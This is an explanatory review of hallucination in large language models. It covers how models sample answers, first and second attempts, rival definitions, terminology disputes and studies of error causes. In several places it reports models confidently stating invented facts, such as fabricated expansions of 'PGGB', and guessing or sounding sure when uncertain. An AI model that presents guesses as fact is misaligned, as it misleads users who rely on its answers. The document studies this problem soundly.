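# Hallucination and First-Attempt Errors in Large Language Models: Definitions, Mechanisms and Measurement

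## How a language model answers, and what counts as a first attempt

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They answer questions on almost any subject, but some of their answers are false and read just like the true ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. Sometimes the same model gives the right answer when the user asks again, words the question differently or tells it to check.

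On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?", and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). GPT-5, then the model behind ChatGPT, replied that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are made up, and Claude's doesn't fit the letters. None of the chatbots seems to have searched the web, though the sentence about this in the paper's methods appears to be missing a "not".

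The letters PGGB do have real meanings. In *Building pangenome graphs*, Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) present a genomics program called PanGenome Graph Builder, or PGGB. The Production Guild of Great Britain, a film and television body that dates from 1999, uses the same four letters for itself in its *Production Guild 25th Anniversary Edition*. A chatbot could have given either meaning, asked which field the user had in mind, or said that it did not know.

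### From tokens to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far, its context, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. For an answer made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole is a product:

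P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each new token depends on what the user wrote and on what the model has already written. Once GPT-5 had produced "Polynomial", its next word depended partly on that one.

There are two basic ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "your" would come up about 15 times in a hundred. Most chatbots sample, because greedy text tends to be dull and repetitive. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. The program divides each score u by τ before converting it:

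P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 the probability reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

A chatbot that samples its output gives one of many answers it could have given. If a model has a 0.2 probability of answering a question correctly, a single answer will be wrong 80% of the time, but five independent answers will include at least one correct answer about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

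In practice, greedy decoding does not quite remove this variation, even though the same context should always have the same most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server, can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the small difference in totals can change which one is chosen.

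### What the model brings and what it is given

The scores come from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, this text provides only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking sentences as true or false.

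Post-training follows pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model learns from sample questions and requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of responses in which the better one has been marked, usually by a person. These stages turn a predictor of web text into a model that answers questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false answers likely and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing.

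The information a model retains from all this, stored in its weights, is its parametric knowledge. A model can also use text in its context, such as a document the user pastes in or pages a search tool retrieves. The model answered the PGGB question without search, so it relied on parametric knowledge alone.

A language model's weights do not change during a conversation. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt alters only the context and the network's temporary activity. So a chatbot that corrects itself in its second reply has the same stored knowledge it had when it wrote the first.

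Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls this thinking, whether the model was trained to do it or is an ordinary model that a user has asked to reason step by step. The thinking becomes part of the context, so the final answer depends on it. Some models let the user switch thinking on and off. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses three of these to compare answers from the same weights with and without thinking. DeepSeek had its thinking mode on when it produced "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

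### The first attempt

A first attempt is the answer a model gives to the original question, before any feedback, review or repeat of the question. The thinking a model does before it replies blurs this definition a little. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined the thinking of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. Models often kept thinking after reaching one, sometimes through several more, but over 90% of these further stretches left the answer unchanged. The user sees none of this thinking as a separate reply, so all of it belongs to the first attempt, including any change of answer.

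The same goes for a web search that the model runs before it replies. The reply is still a first attempt, but it no longer tests parametric knowledge alone. A first attempt also depends on the text around the question. Chatbots usually place a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer, before the user's message. Two products built on the same model can therefore give different first attempts at the same question.

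A first attempt at a factual question can be right, wrong or an abstention. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a broad definition of abstention, "the refusal to answer a query", which includes safety refusals. For factual questions, a narrower definition is enough, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count "I don't know", "I am not sure" and replies that point out a fault in the question as abstentions, but not direct answers without enough of a caveat.

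Some replies express doubt but still give an answer that a grader could mark right or wrong, such as "I am not sure but maybe 1932." *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) groups these replies with abstentions as expressed uncertainty. By contrast, GPT-5's reply about PGGB expressed no doubt that "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" was one meaning of the letters, although it opened with a caveat that they can mean different things in different contexts.

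### Five kinds of second attempt

A second attempt is any later answer to the same question. People get one in at least five ways, which differ in how much new information they give the model.

The simplest way to try again is to sample again, which means asking the identical question in a new conversation. The model receives no new information, so only the random draw changes. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard measure, Pass@K, which is the share of tasks on which at least one of K independent answers is right. Sampling again also shows the person asking how much the answers vary. When OpenAI asked a chatbot for the title of one researcher's dissertation, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. Giving the same wrong title three times would have suggested that the chatbot assigned that title a high probability. If a wrong answer has a probability of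 0.9, two new samples will both produce it 81% of the time, and sampling again will seldom help.

Rephrasing changes the words of a question but keeps its meaning. The next-token probabilities depend on the exact tokens in the context, so a new wording can shift them even if it adds no information about the answer. Kim and colleagues tested whether their paraphrases added such information by comparing the probability of the correct answer after the original question with its probability after each paraphrase. The differences centered near zero, both for questions that some rewording fixed and for questions that none did. A rewording can easily add a hint by accident. For example, "What is PGGB short for?" is only a paraphrase, but "What does the genomics tool PGGB stand for?" includes a hint that could itself explain a right answer.

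In a review without new information, the user asks the model to check its own answer and revise it if necessary. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) calls this intrinsic self-correction. In some of the paper's tests, the model revised its first answer directly, and in others it wrote a critique first. The context then includes the first answer and any critique, both written by the model. A review can still help when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with a puzzle whose solution has to satisfy stated conditions. The experimenter has to request a review of right and wrong answers alike, because a request made only after mistakes would reveal that the answer was wrong.

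Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it outside information, though often very little. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest form of this feedback, in which the model sees its failed attempts and a request to try again. How much information the feedback gives depends on how many other answers are possible. It reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, but for someone's birthday it only reduces the possible dates from 365 to 364.

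Liu and colleagues prove that the best strategy with access to its past failures does at least as well as the best one that answers afresh each time, because it can avoid repeating them. Real models may not use that advantage. When a model that the team had trained only on single replies failed five times in a row, it gave the identical answer all five times in about 70% of cases. Yen and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback: a bare verdict, detailed test results and written criticism. They note that test results can reveal the expected output. A model that succeeds after seeing that output has had far more help than one told only that its answer was wrong.

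Checking with a tool adds the most new information. The model searches the web, consults a database or runs code, and the result enters its context. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) classes this as external correction, because the outside source can fill gaps in what the model has stored. A search for PGGB could turn up the guild or the genomics program, and the model would then only need to read the result. A right answer obtained this way is useful to the person asking, but it doesn't show that the model could have produced it from its weights.

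### The puzzle

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly, then answers a paraphrase of it correctly. If the weights have not changed and the paraphrase did not contain the answer, the model seems to have had what it needed the first time. Kim and colleagues base a test on this reasoning, treating a piece of knowledge as accessible if some equivalent wording, instruction or decoding setting produces the correct answer.

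A single correct answer on a second try is weak evidence that the model knew the answer to a yes-or-no question, because guessing would be right about half the time. It is stronger evidence when the answer is a rare name or an exact date, which is much harder to guess. If the model was told that its first answer was wrong, it may have reached the right one by elimination.

Researchers have several possible explanations for a wrong first answer. One is missing knowledge, where the weights never held the fact or held too little of it to use. Another is failed recall, where the fact is stored but the question does not bring it out. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can name the Boardwalk club as the place where the band Oasis played its first gig, but cannot name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. A third is guessing, where the model has too little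 information but answers instead of abstaining. A fourth is commitment, where the words already written affect the rest of the answer, so that a poor opening leads to a poor ending. The last is chance, where sampling produced a wrong answer although a right one was also likely.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same reply. For instance, missing knowledge would explain why GPT-5 did not give the Production Guild, but not why it offered an expansion at all. Kalai and colleagues print only one answer from each chatbot, which is too little to tell the explanations apart.

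## What counts as a hallucination

Few researchers would hesitate to call the three made-up expansions of PGGB hallucinations, but other answers divide the field. Here are six:

- A user pastes in a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address.
- A model summarizes a news article and adds a true sentence that the article does not contain.
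- A model with no information about a person's birthday names a date and happens to be right.
- A model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418. The product is 408.
- In December 2024 a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics. The model's training data end in September 2023, so it names the Tokyo Games rather than the Paris ones.
- A model replies "I am not sure, but perhaps X", and X is false.

The Holmes case comes from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), and the Olympic case from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). Each paper uses its example to argue for its own definition.

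### Departing from a source

The word "hallucination" entered language technology through machine translation, where, according to Liu and colleagues, it first referred to translations unrelated to the original text. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of definitions across many fields, records an early description of such output as "fluent but irrelevant". Summarization researchers then applied the word to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true.

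*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ziwei Ji and colleagues, covered these tasks and several others. Later papers often quote its definition of hallucination as "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The survey also helped standardize the distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. An extrinsic hallucination may well be true.

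*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) shows that schemes like this one conflict even on a simple task. A program receives three facts about a place x: it is a restaurant, it serves Italian food and its prices are low. "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" adds a detail, so it is an extrinsic hallucination. "x is a veggie restaurant" gets the same label, although it also omits the Italian food and the low prices. Under a rival scheme, an output is a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if the input does not follow from the output. This separates the two sentences but puts "x is a veggie restaurant" in the same class as "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which contradicts the input.

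Van Deemter's repair is to ask which way logical consequence runs. With ⊨ for "entails" and ¬ for "not", there are five possibilities:

- input ⊨ output and output ⊨ input: the two match.
- input ⊨ output, but not the reverse: the output is too weak ("x is an Italian restaurant").
- output ⊨ input, but not the reverse: the output is too strong ("x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant").
- Neither entails the other, but both could be true ("x is a veggie restaurant").
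- Neither entails the other, and input ⊨ ¬output: they contradict each other ("x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant").

The whole scheme fits only tasks where the output should express everything in the input. A summary has to leave things out, so it should follow from the input, but the input won't follow from it. A question such as "What does PGGB stand for?" contains too little information for an answer to follow from it.

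### Conflicting with the world

After chatbots began answering from knowledge stored in their parameters, researchers widened the definition to include false statements about the world. Bang and colleagues describe a much-cited survey by Huang and colleagues that divides hallucinations into two kinds. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the given context or the output's own logic. Factuality hallucinations contradict known facts or are fabricated.

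*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into three types. An input-conflicting hallucination deviates from what the user supplied. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts the model's own earlier text, as when an answer about the head of the NBA first names Adam Silver and later names his predecessor, David Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge, as when a model named Urraca of Castile as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal, whose mother was Dulce of Barcelona.

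Zhang and colleagues also count anything unverifiable as fact-conflicting, so that people can apply the standard. They acknowledge that others disagree, because the rule covers harmless output such as an idea for a research paper. They treat "Sorry, I don't know" as a separate problem, under-informativeness.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The reply about Holmes is factual but unfaithful to the passage.

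### Conflicting with the training data

Bang and colleagues object to mixing hallucination with factuality because judging factuality takes an authority outside the model, and authorities can be disputed or out of date. They would judge a model only against what it has had access to. They call a generation an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination if it is "not consistent with the *training data*" and the input can neither support nor refute it.

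Under this definition, the model that names the Tokyo Games is wrong but does not hallucinate, because its answer agrees with its training data. A factually true answer can also be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town and asks where the Games were held according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though the Games were in Paris. The distinction matters in practice because abstaining when information is missing reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge.

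The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" changed between the 2022 survey and *HalluLens*, both of which Ziwei Ji co-wrote. The survey classifies a true but unsupported sentence in a summary as extrinsic, while *HalluLens* classifies it as intrinsic because the input does not contain it.

This definition is hard to apply because testers seldom have the training data. *HalluLens* uses questions from Wikipedia and assumes that most advanced models have trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls this a "documented approximation", an improvement on leaving the assumption unstated.

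Training data also contain falsehoods and contradictions. Bang and colleagues do not count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if the model is repeating a web page's mistake. Ravichander (2025) and three co-authors, in *HALoGEN*, do count such cases, and distinguish three types of hallucination: errors from misremembered training data, errors from wrong training data, and fabrications. Van Deemter points out that if all the training data count as the input, that input is inconsistent, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

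Theorists avoid this problem by using idealized definitions. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. Under this definition, even a true statement is a hallucination if Wikipedia doesn't contain it.

### Plausible and confident falsehoods

OpenAI's 2025 article on hallucinations defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models" and also as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". The paper behind the article is more formal. It divides all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and counts an error as a hallucination if it contains at least one plausible falsehood. A misspelled greeting is an error but not a hallucination, because it contains no falsehood.

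In their notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) record a looser definition from a lecture by Kalai, the paper's first author: "false information that a language model outputs". This drops the requirements of plausibility and confidence. It therefore counts "I am not sure, but perhaps X" as a hallucination when X is false, whereas a definition that requires confidence does not.

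"Confident" can describe either the wording of an answer or the probability the model gave it. Kim and colleagues, who define hallucination as confident incorrectness, use the wording and call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. By this definition, a model that states an expansion of PGGB without hedging is confident, even if that expansion was only slightly more probable than a dozen others.

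OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3, when there is only one. The paper treats this as an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the user's prompt. A calculation error, such as a wrong product, could qualify for the same reason.

According to the paper, its main proof also covers the rival definition based on training data. This is because the proof assumes training data without errors, and a falsehood cannot be grounded in data that contain only truths. Real training data include mistakes and go out of date, so the two definitions then give different verdicts.

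### A definition with adjustable parts

Liu and colleagues argue that everyone has been using the same definition with different standards of truth. Their version makes the standard explicit. For an input x and an output y, the tester specifies:

- a reference world model W, which fixes what is true. It consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of the interaction, and rules for which combinations are allowed. In practice it could be a document, a database or the position on a chessboard.
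- a view function V(W, x), which picks out the part of that world relevant to the input and available to the model.
- a conflict policy P, which settles which source wins when two disagree.
- a truth function T, which marks each claim c as true, false or unknown, given W and P.

If C(y) is the set of separate claims in the output, then

y hallucinates ⇔ there is a claim c in C(y) with T(x, c) = false

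In the summarization example, an article reports that TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. A model writes in its summary that TechCorp beat expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. Here W is the set of facts in the article, V gives the model the whole article, and under P no outside knowledge can override it. Of the summary's three claims, the revenue figure is true, but the claims about expectations and praise are false, and either false claim would be enough to make the summary a hallucination.

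Suppose the summary also correctly gave the year TechCorp was founded, which the article never mentions. In another of the paper's examples, the truth function returns "unknown" when a model states a fictional country's population, which the reference documents do not give. If it also returns "unknown" for the founding year, the year is not a hallucination under the paper's definition. Yet it is a clear example of one under the definition used by summarization researchers, which Liu and colleagues want theirs to cover. The framework does not include a rule that makes any claim missing from the article false, but a tester could add one to classify the year as a hallucination.

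The paper also reserves "hallucination" for wrong beliefs about the world. It excludes planning mistakes and cases where a model may be uncertain but has learned to sound sure. The formula cannot distinguish this false confidence from a mistaken belief, because it uses only the claims in the output, and both can produce the same false sentence.

The tester still has to use judgment to split the output into claims and decide which source takes precedence, and Liu and colleagues do not claim otherwise. For open questions, they recommend a limited, dated reference, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that this measures agreement with the reference rather than absolute truth. Even if their unification is incomplete, they are right that a report that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little until the researchers state what they compared the answers with.

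### The six cases side by side

The table applies each definition as worded. Only some of the verdicts come from the definitions' authors, such as Bang and colleagues' verdict on the Olympics. The rest are interpretations of the wording, and several are debatable.

| Case | Source-based, 2022 survey | Faithfulness and factuality | Bang and colleagues | OpenAI | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
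| Holmes has no real address | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, unfaithful | Yes, intrinsic | No | Yes if the passage is the reference, no if the real world is |
| True sentence missing from the article | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, unfaithful | Yes, intrinsic | No | No, unless missing claims count as false |
| Lucky correct birthday | No source to compare | No | Yes, if the training data lack the date | No | No |
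| 17 × 24 = 418 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Tokyo as the latest Olympics | No source to compare | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the reference is up to date |
| "Not sure, but perhaps X" | No source to compare | Unclear | Unclear | No, if confidence is required | Outside the definition |

No case gets the same verdict in every column, though the multiplication comes closest. Its verdict is unclear under the source-based definition because the prompt contains the two numbers but not their product, and under *HalluLens* because the training data may cover multiplication without containing this particular problem.

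Under any definition based on truth, a model that guesses a person's birthday hallucinates only if the guess is wrong, even though it does the same thing when the guess is right. This matters most on yes-or-no questions, where a model that always guessed would avoid hallucinating about half the time.

Liu and colleagues say that "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true". They would judge a hedged claim only if it could be shown wrong, as "X is 70% likely" could. Kim and colleagues don't count answers that express uncertainty as hallucinations, because the stated uncertainty gives the reader a reason to check, which a confident error does not.

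From here on, "hallucination" means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, except where a named author uses a narrower sense. A correctly guessed birthday stated as fact is a hallucination because nothing supports it, but a hedged guess is not.

### How researchers use the word

Kim and colleagues checked which definitions researchers actually adopt. They collected the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, 91 in all, and sorted them by definition:

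| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| Confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a given source | 19 | 21% |
| Output that is inconsistent within one response | 4 | 4% |

They also recorded how each of the 91 papers handled uncertainty. Of these, 55 treated all wrong outputs alike, 11 used signs of uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination, and 25 at least acknowledged a difference between the two.

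The team then surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them its own hypotheses. Twenty-three said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between a model lacking the relevant knowledge and misapplying knowledge it has.

Participation was voluntary and 24 is a small sample, but a split of 23 to 1 is hard to attribute to chance. The audit's categories are rougher. It lists *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although *HalluLens* distinguishes hallucination from factual error. None of the four categories fits a definition based on training data. The 35% also combines papers that require confidence with papers that require only plausibility. The shares are therefore approximate, but they clearly show that papers with the same word in their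 titles often measure different things.

### Misleading truths and unequal errors

All these definitions classify an output as either a hallucination or not, which Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, considers too simple for real use. If a program summarizing a medical consultation falsely reports that the patient was vomiting, the error could affect treatment, whereas the same error about the patient's wife probably wouldn't. A system that hallucinates more often can therefore be better if fewer of its errors cause harm.

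True statements can mislead as well. Reiter describes a basketball report that says Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count as a hallucination any statement that leads the reader to a false belief, even if it is literally true. Van Deemter extends the concern to omissions. A weather forecast that leaves out a coming hurricane misinforms its audience even if every sentence in it is true.

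The drawback of Reiter's rule is that the verdict depends on what readers infer, and readers differ. For example, people disagreed about whether it was a hallucination to say that a team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage, because some took the term to cover two players and others three. Van Deemter expects substantial disagreement if people try to label essays for half-truths. Liu and colleagues' definition could cover misleading truths if the tester counted a sentence's implications among its claims, but someone would still have to decide what the sentence implies.

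### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception with no external stimulus. Critics object to the term because a language model perceives nothing. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports Smith and colleagues' argument that "confabulation" would be a better word. In medicine, confabulation means producing false memories without intent to deceive, so the word suggests faulty recall rather than faulty perception.

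Kim and colleagues reply that the clinical term "confabulation" is too specific to cover all errors, since it refers to gaps in memory. They keep "hallucination" as the general word and use "confabulation" only for confident errors that persist under every equivalent wording and setting. They call errors that some rewording corrects "semantic illusions", after a puzzle in psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark.

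"Fabrication" has more support among researchers. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which about 40% preferred it. *AI Hallucinations* favors "fact fabrication" because it covers many of the same cases without the negative connotations, and notes a wider concern about accidentally giving AI human characteristics. "Fabrication" suits an invented expansion of PGGB better than it suits a miscounted letter or a misread document, and *HALoGEN* uses it for only one of its three types of error.

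Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the term "bullshit" in 2024, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives a similar summary of the philosophical objection to "hallucination", which is that the model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything. The description fits guessing rather well, and the OpenAI paper compares models to students who bluff in written exams. But if a model is indifferent to truth, it is also indifferent when it answers correctly, so "bullshit" describes how it produces all its text and cannot single out the errors.

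Liu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to ban or replace the word "hallucination" because it is already so entrenched. OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also keeps the word, but notes that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

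## Whether hallucination causes a wrong answer or only names it

If the word "hallucination" is here to stay, it matters what it can explain. People often use it to account for a mistake: "The first answer was wrong because the model hallucinated." That sentence combines three claims:

- The model's first answer was wrong.
- The model hallucinated when it gave that answer.
- If the model had not hallucinated, the answer would not have been wrong.

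If "hallucinated" means that the model gave a false answer, then saying that the model was wrong because it hallucinated is circular, like saying that a patient has a fever because her temperature is high. Defining hallucination as a confident false answer doesn't explain the error either. Under that definition, putting "perhaps" before the answer would stop it from being a hallucination but wouldn't make it correct.

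Hallucination can explain a wrong answer if the word refers to a process, such as writing plausible text where the model lacks knowledge or fails to use the knowledge it has. A model can go through this process and still be right, as when it guesses a birthday correctly, and it can make errors in other ways, such as miscopying a number. Evidence can then settle whether the process produced a particular wrong answer.

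Liu and colleagues also have a process in mind, a model's faulty internal picture of the world. They accept that the accuracy of this picture doesn't always match the accuracy of the output. A model with an excellent internal picture of a chess game could still make overconfident statements when it has only partial information, and a model with a poor picture could avoid false statements by abstaining. A faulty internal picture is therefore a possible cause of false statements, but their formula uses only the output, so it cannot show that the picture was the cause.

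### What a test needs

To test whether hallucination causes wrong answers, a researcher needs a way to identify the hallucination process without looking at whether the answer is wrong. Otherwise, hallucinated answers are wrong by definition. The researcher then needs to change that process and see whether the error rate changes.

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) came close to such a test in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, which used a graph-coloring puzzle. The prompt described a graph of eight points by listing every edge, meaning every line that joins two points. It then asked whether four colors were enough to color the points so that no edge joined two of the same color. The models' usual mistake was to call a solvable puzzle impossible.

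The two researchers noticed edges in DeepSeek-R1's thinking that were not in the prompt. Where a model's thinking was visible, they searched both right and wrong answers for these invented edges, and found many in responses that did not make the usual mistake. They then checked whether each wrong "impossible" would have been correct if the invented edges had been real. It would have been correct in 15 of 16 cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview on one version of the puzzle, and in 33 of 39 for DeepSeek-R1 on another. For Grok 3 Mini Beta on its low-effort setting, it would have been correct in only 17 of 143.

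A model's written thinking may not show how it reached its answer, so the next experiment relied on final answers. The models most often invented an edge between the two highest-numbered points, 6 and 7. Heyman and Zylberberg generated 400 solvable graphs, then 400 more that were solvable only because that edge was absent. Almost all the models made more errors on the second set.

Both sets had the same range of edge counts, so extra edges do not explain the difference. The trap graphs might have been harder for some other reason, such as having fewer valid colorings. However, in a separate check that held the number of edges constant, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on graphs that are harder to color one point at a time, which is some evidence against this explanation.

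The experiment changed how much harm an invented edge would do, but not how often models invented one. The evidence would be stronger if preventing the inventions reduced the errors. Still, the explanation "wrong because the model invented an edge" could have failed, and it mostly did fail for Grok's errors on the ordinary graphs. It is also much narrower than "wrong because the model hallucinated". The models misread the question rather than lacking knowledge, since the prompt contained every edge.

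### Errors with other causes

Filling a gap in knowledge does not explain any of these wrong first answers:

- Misread questions: a model treats points 6 and 7 as connected when the prompt lists no such edge.
- Slips in calculation: Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, gave models an engineering problem that included the formula for a gas's viscosity and the values to put into it. Qwen3-235B divided 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹ and wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. The result should have been about 6.763 × 10¹³.
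- Letter counting: DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. A model receives the word as a few tokens, not as eight letters, so it cannot simply read the letters off.
- False beliefs in the training data: Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that credits the light bulb to Thomas Edison alone, because so many texts do.
- Outdated facts: a model names the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris ones have taken place.
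- Ambiguous questions: a user who asks what PGGB stands for has the film guild in mind, and the model answers "PanGenome Graph Builder".
- Faulty answer keys and grading: the expected answer to another of Gull and colleagues' problems was cos(15πn/8), and a model gave cos(πn/8). The two are equal for every whole number n, but the automatic check gave only half credit.

Alansari and Luqman use "hallucination" broadly enough to include answering 50 to "What is the output of 5+5x5?" In that sense, most of the errors in the list are hallucinations, although they have little in common except being wrong.

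The cause is harder to identify in some cases. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that was asked to explain recent breakthroughs in energy and described "quantum solar cells" by a nonexistent Dr. Sarah Lin. They blame the question's vague wording. That wording left the model free to choose a breakthrough, but it could have chosen a real one. A better explanation seems to be that the model wrote plausible text without knowledge behind it.

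### How often each kind of error occurs

In a version of their study that covers models from 2026, Gull and colleagues had three engineering experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. The experts assigned each answer to the first category that applied from an ordered list of six. Hallucination was first on the list, so any answer that contained one should have been put there, whatever else was wrong with it. Only three answers were, all from gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the four models. Calculation error was last on the list and accounted for 87. Another 23 answers used a wrong formula, which may mean that the model did not know the right one or failed to recall it. Even if all 23 are counted with the three hallucinations as cases where the model filled a gap in what it knew or could recall, the total is 26 of 137, or 19%.

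Researchers have sorted errors in other subjects too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 24 models' failed first attempts at visual tasks. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025) classifies errors on an earth science exam. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies errors on mathematics problems and can give one wrong answer several labels.

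| Analysis | Errors | Largest classes | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull and colleagues | 137 answers | Calculation 64%, formula 17%, setup 9% | 2% |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | 8,573 answers | Perception 53%, inferring what the image implies 41% | No such class |
| *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* | 36 errors | Perception 43%, reasoning 25% | 6% factual, 11% "process" |
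| *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* | 582 labels in four main classes | Logic 40%, understanding the problem 32%, arithmetic and algebra 23% | No such class |

These shares do not apply to chatbots in general. In most of these tasks, the question supplies much of the information the model needs, so missing knowledge causes few errors. It would cause a much larger share of the errors on a test about obscure birthdays.

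The shares also depend on how researchers define the categories. Misidentifying an object, person or role caused 20% of the failures in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and some research on image models would call a misidentified object a hallucination. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) groups hallucinated information with misread questions and bad deductions, so it gives no separate share for hallucination. It does separate out errors in which the model reasons correctly and then picks the wrong option, which made up nearly 30% of GPT-4o's errors on the first level of an exam for financial analysts.

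### Blaming the prompt or the model

A label given after the fact describes an error without testing its cause. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, try to get at causes by experiment. They put questions to five openly available models, including LLaMA 2 and others from 2023, using five types of prompt: a plain question, a question preceded by worked examples, one with explicit instructions, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a vague or misleading one. For each model they calculate a prompt sensitivity:

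PS = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Hᵢ − H̄|

Here Hᵢ is the model's hallucination rate with prompt type i, n is the number of prompt types, and H̄ is the model's average rate across them. A model that hallucinates on 20% of questions with each of four prompt types and on 40% with the fifth averages 24%, so its PS is 0.064. Model variability (MV) is calculated the same way, but across models with the prompt held fixed.

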